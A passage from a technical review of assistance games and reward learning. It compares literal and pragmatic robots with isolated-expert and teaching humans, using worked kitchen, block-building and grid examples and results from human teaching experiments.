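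A follow-up varied $\lambda$, the parameter that sets how close to optimal R expects H to be. Regret was lowest for intermediate values. At $\lambda = 0$, R expects H to move at random, so it learns nothing about $\theta$ from her actions. When $\lambda$ is very large, R expects a perfect path, and because many values of $\theta$ share the same perfect path, H cannot show R which one is hers. A robot that allows for some imperfection is easier to teach, and a designer can use this result without solving a game.

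One referee of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether the advantage came from H giving only one demonstration. The approximation makes a single path resemble the average of many, which suggests that having only one demonstration explains at least part of the advantage. An isolated expert who started from several squares would probably reveal more of the grid without trying to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report a condition with several demonstrations, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the advantage would remain.

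All of these runs simulated H with a formula, and another referee objected to the lack of real data. The paper still ends its theoretical discussion by predicting that experienced human users will give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast rather than ones that earn the most reward.

### Whether people teach by demonstration

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested a similar prediction in the same year. Their model begins with an observer who reads a demonstration $j$ as a literal robot would, and who ends up with a belief $P(\theta \mid j)$. A teacher then picks demonstrations according to how strongly they lead that observer to the truth:

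$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) = \frac{P(\theta \mid j)^\alpha}{\sum_{j'} P(\theta \mid j')^\alpha}.$$

In the grass example, the observer's probability that the grass is allowed is 1 after seeing a person walk on it and 1/3 after seeing her walk on the pavement. With $\alpha = 1$, a teacher who knows the grass is allowed walks on it with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an isolated expert. With $\alpha = 2$, the teacher walks on it with probability 0.9.

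In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and half had to show its location to a partner, whose later success determined their bonus. Some routes were more informative than others. Going right and then up, for instance, was less informative because it looked at first like heading for a different goal. People showing the goal took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, even though reaching the goal was enough to reveal it. The others took it on an average of 1.05. On trials with the third goal, the people showing it also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

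The second experiment is closer to reward learning. In it, 58 people walked across a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal. Each colour could be safe or lose them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. Half also knew that a partner would watch them and then walk across a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

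The people with a partner visited more varied colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and walked back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching it, recovered the reward better from their paths than from the others' paths. As in the paperclip game, a literal robot benefited from teaching without any change to its design.

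Ho and colleagues found no difference between the groups in points won, so this teaching was nearly free. It was also far from universal. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the data by comparing an isolated expert with a pedagogic human who gets a bonus whenever the observer's belief in the true $\theta$ rises:

$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta)\big).$$

The weight $\kappa$ is a free parameter here, whereas in an assistance game the value of informing R comes from the reward R will later earn. The isolated expert model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those the experimenters had asked and paid to teach. Milli and Dragan got a much better fit by letting each action come from either model, and the best mixture for the group was an equal one. The best mixtures for individuals varied widely, so a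 robot that assumed everyone was teaching would misread some of them.

In a longer paper, *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants demonstrations from the tile task and asked them which colours were safe. Demonstrations made for a partner raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by only 14%. Most of the benefit thus came from how the demonstrator behaved, and little came from observers interpreting that behaviour in a more sophisticated way. However, observers who were told nothing may have guessed that a demonstrator walking in circles was trying to communicate.

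Ho, Cushman and colleagues also tested whether people would give up points to inform a partner. Eighty participants crossed a grid with "jumper" tiles, which could carry them over the next square. Strong jumpers worked three times out of four and weak ones once in four. Participants lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Some had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer. They jumped more often than participants who only had to reach the goal, and more of their jumps risked a red tile.

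The risk was informative because only someone who believed the jumpers were strong would try to clear a red tile with one. A simulated teacher who assumed that her partner would learn only from where she landed, not from what she was trying to do, did not take these extra risks. The hidden fact was how the tiles worked, not what the demonstrator wanted, but people still behaved as Theorem 3 predicts. They accepted a likely loss on their own turn because the partner's response was worth more.

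The partners in these experiments were supposed to be other people. People are worse at teaching robots, which learn in less familiar ways. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people who taught a robot a concept without advice were suboptimal in several respects, and that people taught much faster once they used the optimal strategy. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) likewise reports that people often don't produce optimal teaching sequences on their own. Instructions also helped people teach by demonstration in a user study in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012).

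Practice may have lasting effects. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices taught a robot arm to reach a target by scoring eight of its movements. Half of them trained with a display of the ideal score next to their own. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they had practised and by 70% on one they had not. Scoring movements differs from demonstrating them, but the result fits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' suggestion that computing an optimal policy pair could help train human teachers.

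A teacher also needs to track what the robot currently believes, which H can calculate in a simple game but people working with real robots can't. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a robot learning to carry a mug of coffee acts out what it has learned so far. The experimenters then ask participants for a demonstration that focuses on "just what the robot doesn't understand".

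People who have a theory of how a machine learns adapt to it without being told to. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants, including older ones, changed their behaviour when they believed it would get them better recommendations. This supports Hadfield-Menell's example of users who avoid certain clicks. In a survey after the experiment, people said that on the platforms they use, they act both to help the algorithm and to hide things from it. An assistance game accounts only for the helping, because H has no reason to hide anything from a robot that shares her reward and responds well to what it learns.

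## Planning when the human responds to the robot's plan

A person who avoids a click because of the recommendations it would bring is reacting to something the recommender system hasn't done yet. R still has an ordinary POMDP to solve if the human reacts only to what R has already done, but not if the human's behavior depends on R's plan.

### Reacting to the past and reacting to the plan

If H reacts only to what R has already done, the designer can add H's memory to the state, as with the cook who avoids the tomatoes. R can even plan to influence her, because the transition probabilities then include how its actions affect what she does later.

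The same method covers a human who reacts to R's belief, provided that her model of R is fixed. For example, H might assume that R is a literal robot and work out from the shared history what such a robot would believe. The designer can do the same calculation and add the result to the state. H keeps using this model even if the real R interprets her quite differently, so her policy does not depend on the designer's plan. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski treat a related case with Bayesian best-response models of the human and the AI. They show that the AI's problem then reduces to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, a POMDP whose state also tracks what the planner has learned about unknown parts of its model.

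A human who knows R's actual plan is harder to include in single-agent planning. In the two-step kitchen, a plan for R consists of a first action, plus a second action for each first action H might take. The table compares two plans that both start with meat. It gives the reward H can get after each of her first actions if she plays her second step as well as possible.

| H's first action | Plan A: R's second action | Sandwich | Soup | Plan B: R's second action | Sandwich | Soup |
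|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | nothing | 1 | 0 | tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | bread | 0 | 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 | bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | nothing | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose H wants a sandwich and the counter is empty. She takes bread if she knows that R follows plan A and does nothing if she knows that R follows plan B, even though R's first action is the same in both plans. The probability that she takes bread is therefore 1 or 0, depending on the plan. A POMDP allows only one probability here, because the probability of the next state and observation can depend on R's current action but not on what R intends to do afterwards. Malik and colleagues conclude that R's problem is no longer a POMDP when H responds to R's plan.

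Write $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ for a plan, where $a^R$ is R's action now and $v(a^H)$ is the plan R will follow after seeing H take $a^H$. The transition probabilities then depend on all of $\sigma$:

$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, \sigma) = \mathbb{1}\big[a^H = \arg\max_{a} Q_H(s, \theta, a, \sigma)\big]\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta],$$

where $Q_H(s, \theta, a, \sigma)$ is the value to H of taking action $a$ when R follows $\sigma$.

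A sceptic could restore fixed probabilities by treating the entire plan as a single action that R chooses at the start. But the two-step kitchen has 1,024 plans, and adding a third step raises the number to over four trillion. This would also remove the step-by-step structure that POMDP algorithms use.

### Putting the human's choice inside the update

Malik and colleagues found a way to keep that structure. Value iteration works backwards from the last step and calculates what each plan is worth for every state and every $\theta$. If H's policy is given, the value of a plan is

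$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta) \Big[ R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta) \Big].$$

This step is called a Bellman update. In the game nobody supplies $\pi^H$, but the algorithm already has everything H would need to make her choice. Because it works backwards, it has valued every continuation $v(a^H)$ before it gets to $\sigma$. The expression in the large brackets is therefore known for each of H's actions, and it is exactly her Q-value:

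$$Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma) = R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the modified update replaces the average over her actions with a maximum:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma).$$

R then chooses the plan with the highest value averaged over its belief, $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$. (Malik and colleagues let the reward depend on the state alone, so in their version it stands outside the maximum.)

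In the kitchen, the highest entry in every column of the table is 1, so plans A and B are both optimal. A simpler plan is also optimal: R makes meat and then bread, whatever H does. Both recipes need at least one of each, and H can add the other slice of bread or the two tomatoes herself. R doesn't use anything it learns, so only H adapts. A designer who assumed that H always starts with bread would not find this plan, because it spoils every soup with that human.

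### Why the plan is still optimal

The coordinator chooses a decision rule $\delta$ for H along with R's action, and has to compare every possible rule. If R's plan is fixed first, the rule breaks up into separate choices:

$$\max_\delta \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(s, \theta, \delta(\theta), \sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma).$$

In the coordinator's equation, the best action for a human who wants soup depends on what she would have done had she wanted a sandwich. This is because R's next belief depends on her whole decision rule, which assigns an action to each recipe she might want, and R's later actions depend on that belief. If R's complete plan is given, it already specifies how R responds to each of her actions, so her best action can be found for each recipe separately, without R's belief. With ten recipes and four actions, the algorithm compares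 40 Q-values for each plan and state, while the coordinator would compare over a million rules.

This only works because H and R share a reward and H knows $\theta$. If H had a different reward, her favourite action might be bad for R, and the maximum would overstate what R's plan earns. If she didn't know $\theta$, like the person in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* who is still finding out which options she likes, she couldn't work out which action was best for her goal. She also couldn't work this out if R had private information that affected its plan, since she couldn't tell which continuation to expect.

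The planner now chooses only among R's own actions, so its action space has size $|A^R|$ instead of the coordinator's $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$. Malik and colleagues prove that this cuts the time and memory for a single step of value iteration by a factor of about $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The number of plans generated at each step still grows exponentially with the number of H's actions, because the algorithm combines every action of R with every way of assigning a continuation to each of H's actions. In their tests, adding ingredients slowed both the standard and the modified algorithm much more than adding recipes did.

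### Speed and value

With two ingredients, the exact algorithms took the following times to find R's optimal policy:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified algorithm was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. It also solved the kitchen problem with three ingredients in five seconds, where the standard algorithm had failed after two hours.

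Malik and colleagues made the same change to two approximate methods, one of which was point-based value iteration, which plans only for a sample of R's possible beliefs. After an hour of computation, the standard and modified versions both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, with three or four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0. The modified version still reached the maximum with five, six and seven. When Malik and colleagues raised the number of recipes to four instead of adding ingredients, the standard version reached 0.45 and the modified version 0.68.

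The other method, POMCP, estimates the value of plans by simulating many random continuations. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version averaged 0.63, the standard version 0.43, and FV-POMCP, a variant built for teams of agents, 0.51. The reported spread around these averages is wide (about 0.2 for the first two), so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a difference. The difference is clearer with six or seven ingredients, where only the modified version solved the problem. One of the problems Malik and colleagues solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

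They repeated the POMCP test with a simulated Mars rover that H steers for part of the day and that collects rocks by itself for the rest. H knows how valuable each type of rock is, but the rover doesn't. Once the rover could take more than one step on its own, the two older methods ran out of memory almost immediately. The modified method found the optimal policy within two hours when H and the rover took two steps each. That is a big improvement on solving the coordinator's problem, but the grid had only 25 squares.

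Faster algorithms also let Malik and colleagues compare game solutions with the pairing of a literal robot and an isolated expert. In a kitchen with three ingredients, the optimal policy pair made the right meal every time, while the other pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes. In one solution they highlight, H takes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. They call the waiting "pure signaling behavior", since a human working alone would never waste a turn.

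The example is weaker than it looks, because R doesn't need the signal if the game lasts two steps. R can make bread next whether H waited or took tomatoes, and the meal will come out right. Some of the isolated expert's failures may also have causes other than R misunderstanding her. She may start with meat while R is doing the same, and if surplus ingredients spoil the dish, the meal fails before R has had anything to interpret. Teaching helps more when there are too many recipes for one plan to work for all of them.

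### Humans who make mistakes

A real person won't always take the best action. Malik and colleagues therefore also give a version of the update in which H chooses each action with a probability that depends on her Q-values:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s, \theta, \cdot, \sigma)\big)\; Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma).$$

A common model of H is the Boltzmann model, in which she picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_H)$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. H still responds to R's plan, because her Q-values depend on it, but imperfectly.

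In a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, where R's model of H was correct, the two kinds of human did very differently:

| | H is rational | H makes Boltzmann mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| H plans around R's plan | 100% | 97% |
| H is an isolated expert | 70% | 48% |

Malik and colleagues also tried robots with the wrong model of H, which raises the separate question of how robust a pragmatic robot is.

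They prove optimality only for the version with the maximum. When H can make mistakes, the best plan for R to commit to in advance may not be the best one to carry out after a mistake. Suppose H has a good action that leads to a reward of 1 and a bad one, and that after the bad one R can either rescue half the reward or let the meal fail. Let $\beta$ be 5. If H knows that R will rescue her, she compares 1 with 0.5, slips 7.6% of the time, and the average reward is about 0.96. If she knows that R won't, she compares 1 with 0, slips only 0.7% of the time, and the average is 0.99. R should therefore commit to letting the meal fail, but once H has slipped, R would do better to rescue half the reward. An algorithm that discards inferior continuations as it works backwards will miss the plan with the higher average. With a rational human this can't happen, because she never takes the bad action.

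Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that computed its half of an optimal policy pair and one that treated H as an isolated expert. The task had three ingredients, two steps and two to five recipes, and R moved first. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch.

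Across all tasks, the student robot was only marginally more successful ($p = 0.08$). It did significantly better with five recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one explained that she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This mildly supports the sufficiency claim. If people teach whatever robot they work with, recordings made with the observer robot would already contain the teaching, and a designer could fit a fixed model to them.

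### Choosing a plan and letting the human respond

The modified update lets us solve the game by searching over R's plans alone, valuing each plan as if the human knows it and responds as well as she can. This makes R what game theorists call a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a strategy first and lets the other respond. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that when the players share a payoff, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium whichever player leads. H and R can therefore do as well with R leading as they would in the best equilibrium.

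A designer who keeps refitting a fixed model to new recordings has no such guarantee. In the game with ten closed boxes, touching boxes at random and ignoring the touches are best responses to each other, so another round of recording changes nothing. The search over plans, however, includes a robot that opens whichever box H touches. A human who knows which box is right would touch it, so this plan has a value of 1 and the search selects it.

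This partly supports the sceptic's view. The planner chooses only R's behaviour, no coordinator is needed, and the designer can write down a formula for H's behaviour beforehand. But the formula gives a different human policy for every robot plan. A model like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used for their Minecraft assistant depends on the state and the goal, so it predicts the same behaviour whatever assistant the designer is considering. In the box game, no policy estimated from people who touch at random leads to the good robot, so the sufficiency claim, which is about fixed human models, fails there. A weaker claim still holds, that searching over R's plans is enough if the designer knows how people would respond to each of them.

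H has to know how R would react even to actions she never takes, since she uses those reactions to decide against them. People who have used the same robot for months may come close, but someone meeting it for the first time will not. The search also remains hard. For a repeated version of the game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a $1 - 1/e$ share (about 63%) of the best joint reward unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

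### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

A year before the modified update, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) solved small assistance games with an imperfect human by a different method. The method comes from research on human teaching, where a teacher chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion and the learner knows this. Here, as in any assistance game, H teaches only as far as teaching raises the shared reward.

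H sees R's action before she picks her own. She is more likely to pick actions that lead to a high value, given R's current belief $b$:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

R knows this and updates its belief accordingly:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

The two equations depend on each other because the value of H's action depends on what R will believe afterwards, and what R should believe depends on how valuable the action was to H under each $\theta$. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end and find a fixed point at every step, meaning a policy for H and an interpretation for R that each make sense given the other. They describe the result as similar to a POMDP, except that R's belief update depends on the values the planner is trying to calculate. R picks its best action afresh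 at each step, so it never lets a meal fail just to deter mistakes.

There may be several fixed points. In one of their examples, H presses a blue or a red button to ask R for a blue or a red object. Suppose both objects are equally likely to be the right one, the right one is worth 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If R reads each button as a request for the object of the same colour, H presses the matching button with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88% of the time, which makes R's interpretation correct. If R reads blue as red and red as blue, H presses the opposite button 88% of the time, and R is again correct. In a third fixed point, R ignores the buttons and flips a coin while H presses at random. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious convention, but the other two fixed points also satisfy the equations.

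The test domain, ChefWorld, has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Only R can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so H can't make soup on her own. In one example, H wants soup, but R initially believes she wants salad. H waits on the second turn. A literal robot still believes she wants salad, and they fail to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, concludes that she wants soup, and finishes it with her. H's actions are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because R interprets them differently.

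With four possible recipes and no initial preference among them, H and R succeeded this often:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2.5$ | $\beta = 5$ | Rational H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated expert and literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At $\beta = 1$, H acts so erratically that neither pair does much better than chance. At $\beta = 2.5$, an error-prone teacher with a pragmatic robot does about as well as a flawless isolated expert with a literal robot. In every case the simulated human behaved exactly as R expected, so the table shows the benefit of the equilibrium only when the human already plays their part in it.

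### One round of reasoning

Computing these fixed points is slow, because R has to plan over all its possible beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which a robot can skip most of the work. They replace the circular reasoning with a short ladder, in which each player responds to the one below:

- H0 is an isolated expert.
- R1 is a literal robot, which reads H as H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who chooses her actions with R1's response in mind.
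- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which reads H as H2.

Each level plans against a fixed model of the level below, so its transition probabilities don't depend on its own plan. To keep the calculation short, each level also assumes that R will know the goal for certain after the current step.

Their example is a building task with four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. H places the third, R sees where, and R places the fourth. Each block can go at the side or on top. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1:

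| H's block, then R's | Wide shape | Tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let $b$ be R's initial belief that H wants the wide shape. An isolated expert who wants the wide shape always builds at the side. One who wants the tall shape is equally happy with either position and builds at the side half the time. If R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

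$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the inference ceiling. It assumes an expert who never errs, so R1 can't exceed it by trusting H more. R1 builds at the side only if this belief exceeds 1/2, which requires $b > 1/3$.

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and H wants the wide shape. If she builds at the side, R1's belief that she wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she builds on top, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by building at the side. Either way she gets the wrong shape, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that H can't steer it. The problem comes from the deadline as well as from how R1 interprets her actions. Each such block at the side doubles the odds R1 gives to the wide shape, so in a longer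 task with more such choices, R1 would come to favour the wide shape after a few of them.

H2 breaks the tie between the two ways of starting the tall shape. She imagines that R1 sometimes errs, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. At $b = 0.2$, this R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The average rewards for H2 are therefore:

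| H2 builds | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She builds at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. R3 knows this, so when she places a block at the side, R3 is certain that she wants the wide shape. R3 then builds at the side too, and they earn the full 2 points. The same happens for every value of $b$ strictly between 0 and 1.

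R3's inference depends on R1's errors. If R1 never erred and $b$ were below 1/3, H2 would get the tall shape whatever she did, so she would be indifferent between her two actions and R3 could conclude nothing from her choice. When $b$ is very low, the errors barely help. At $b = 0.01$, H2's advantage from starting the tall shape on top is only about 0.017. For R3 to believe a side block at that prior, it has to assume a human so careful that her $\beta$ is about 270. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their theorem in the limit of perfect rationality, where even a tiny advantage decides what H does.

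By the theorem, H2 and R3 form an optimal policy pair if the game meets two conditions. First, the actions that are best for H2 under one goal must not be best under any other, so that every action she might take identifies one goal. Second, H's signal must leave the players able to earn as much as if R had known the goal from the start. The proof is that R3 learns the goal from one action, the players then earn what a fully informed team would, and no pair can earn more.

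The first condition requires at least one action for every goal, so a cook with four actions could distinguish at most four recipes. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since H has three actions for infinitely many values of $\theta$ and gives up some reward when she makes one of each. When both conditions hold, the calculation takes time proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$. The algorithm checks the conditions first and reports failure if they don't hold, so a designer would know when to use something else.

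The experiment that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe as empirical validation only evaluates the formulas on the same block-building task for different priors and degrees of rationality. R1's belief levels off at the ceiling as H becomes more rational, while R3's rises towards certainty. Nobody built anything with either robot, so it is still unknown whether people who want the tall shape start it on top.

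The result partly supports and partly undermines the sufficiency claim. R3 plans against a fixed human policy, so a designer could write H2's policy into a hidden-reward POMDP and get an optimal robot without solving the game. The isolated expert is not an adequate fixed model when $b$ is below 1/3, because R1 then builds the wrong shape for everyone who wants the wide one. If $b$ is above 1/3, R1 is good enough, provided that H starts the tall shape on top. The designer gets H2's policy by working out how a person would act towards a robot that learns from her, and doing this once is enough in this class of games.

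## Reaching the joint policy without a coordinator

In the building task, H2 and R3 reach the same convention because both start reasoning from the same isolated expert, who has her own reasons to prefer some blocks to others. Many games have no such starting point. Suppose H wants one of $N$ objects, each equally likely, and can press one of $N$ unmarked buttons without losing reward. R sees which button she presses and fetches an object, and they get a reward of 1 if it's the one she wants.

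A perfect convention gives every object its own button. There are $N!$ of these, which is 2 for two objects and 3,628,800 for ten, and each belongs to an optimal policy pair. But H and R have to use the same one. If H assigns buttons by the rule $\sigma$ and R reads them by the rule $\tau$, R fetches the right object for goal $\theta$ only if $\sigma(\theta) = \tau(\theta)$. If they pick their rules independently at random, the share of goals on which they match is on average

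$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_\theta P\big(\sigma(\theta) = \tau(\theta)\big) = \frac{1}{N}.$$

R would do just as well by ignoring the buttons and guessing. With two objects, R is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. With ten, there is a 37% chance that R fetches the wrong object for every goal, even though each player's policy is half of an optimal pair.

Mismatched players are not best-responding to each other, because either could improve by switching to the other's rule. Other pairs of policies are mutual best responses but not optimal. Suppose there are three objects, and H presses button 1 for the first and button 2 for the other two. R responds to button 1 with the first object and to any other button with the second. H can't get the third object by pressing a different button, and R can't do better than guess between two objects when it sees button 2. Their average reward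 is 2/3, and neither can raise it alone. Similarly, the game with $N$ objects has mutual best responses with average rewards of $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on up to 1.

The ladder of reasoning from the building task doesn't help here. An isolated expert has no reason to prefer one button, so a literal robot learns nothing from her choice and responds the same way to every button. A human who anticipates this has no reason to prefer one either, so a pragmatic robot has nothing to interpret. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the convention in their building task to a Schelling focal point, a solution people gravitate to because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting. Their convention stands out because of how the isolated expert behaves. In practice, real buttons have labels and people point at what they want, which is often enough to establish a convention, but the definition of the game doesn't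 contain that knowledge, so the designer has to add it.

### Literal and pragmatic robots with the wrong human

Even where one convention stands out, R may not know whether H is using it. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, reading a pedagogic human literally or reading an isolated expert as if she were teaching. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four pairings rank as follows:

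$$J(\text{ped}, \text{prag}) \;\ge\; J(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \;\ge\; J(\text{iso}, \text{lit}) \;\ge\; J(\text{iso}, \text{prag}),$$

where each pair lists the human (pedagogic or isolated) and then the robot (pragmatic or literal). The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the isolated expert does, or teaching would be pointless. And the literal robot is a best response to the isolated expert. The pedagogic human doesn't have to teach perfectly for this to hold.

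The ranking applies to a human who teaches a literal robot, and to a robot that expects such teaching. A human who follows some other convention may do worse with a literal robot than an isolated expert would, so the ranking doesn't apply to her.

A variant of the grass example shows what the ranking means for a designer. As before, the grass is allowed half the time, an isolated expert then walks on it half the time, and a pedagogic human always does. But suppose the shortcut is now worth 3 to R if the grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. When a literal robot sees H on the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls only to 1/3, so it still expects to gain from the shortcut and takes it. A pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden and stays off it. The average rewards are:

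| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated expert | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, as the ranking guarantees. However, with the wrong model of the human, the literal robot scores 0.50 less than the best robot for that human, while the pragmatic robot scores only 0.25 less. If a share $q$ of people teach, the pragmatic robot averages $0.75 + 0.75q$, which is higher than the literal robot's average when $q$ exceeds 1/3. The theorem therefore supports choosing a literal robot if the designer cares only about the worst case, but a designer who cares about the average needs to know $q$.

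### Why the literal robot did better with real people

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. Each robot saw a person's path and guessed which of the eight reward functions was true. They scored the robots on how often they guessed correctly, so the test measured inference, not the reward a robot would later earn.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching. Although that difference was not statistically significant, the theory predicts the opposite, and the pragmatic robot used a model of teaching with parameters fitted to these demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated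 teachers who followed the model, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one, so its worse performance with real teachers came from how they differed from the model.

One difference is that some people with a partner to teach behaved like isolated experts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of real teachers, so Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the same share followed it. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who mixed the two kinds of behaviour from one action to the next. When everyone mixed them equally, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, its accuracy was again 90%.

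The grass example suggests that the pragmatic robot is more fragile because it draws conclusions from what H did not do. If a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, her staying on the pavement proves that it is forbidden, but only if she was teaching at that moment. A literal robot draws a weaker conclusion, so it loses less when she just didn't think of walking on the grass.

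This accounts for only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan infer that people departed from the model in other ways they had not identified. They also gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions far better, but the robot inferred the reward no more accurately.

They offer a small example of how a model can predict better and infer worse. Out of nine demonstrations, three come from people with goal A and six from people with goal B:

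| | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An accurate model gives people with goal B a 1/3 chance of choosing demonstration 2 and a 2/3 chance of choosing demonstration 3. A second model reverses these two numbers and makes the data only a quarter as likely. But demonstration 2 is the only ambiguous one. If R considers both goals equally likely beforehand, the accurate model leaves it at even odds after demonstration 2, while the reversed model favours goal B by two to one, which is the true proportion. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 1/8 with the accurate model and 4/27 with the reversed one. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3 in the second figure, which would undo their point, but their data give 4/27.)

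The reversed model infers the goal best only because its error cancels another one. Goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data, so R's even prior is wrong. With the right prior, the accurate model would infer best. The example still shows a risk of choosing a human model by how well it predicts recorded actions, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their Minecraft assistant. A model can score well by predicting parts of behaviour that have nothing to do with the goal.

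### Does a pragmatic robot give H more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that Milli and Dragan's comparison overlooks H's control over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives her more control because it responds more to what she does "regardless of modeling accuracy". Their own building task tests this claim.

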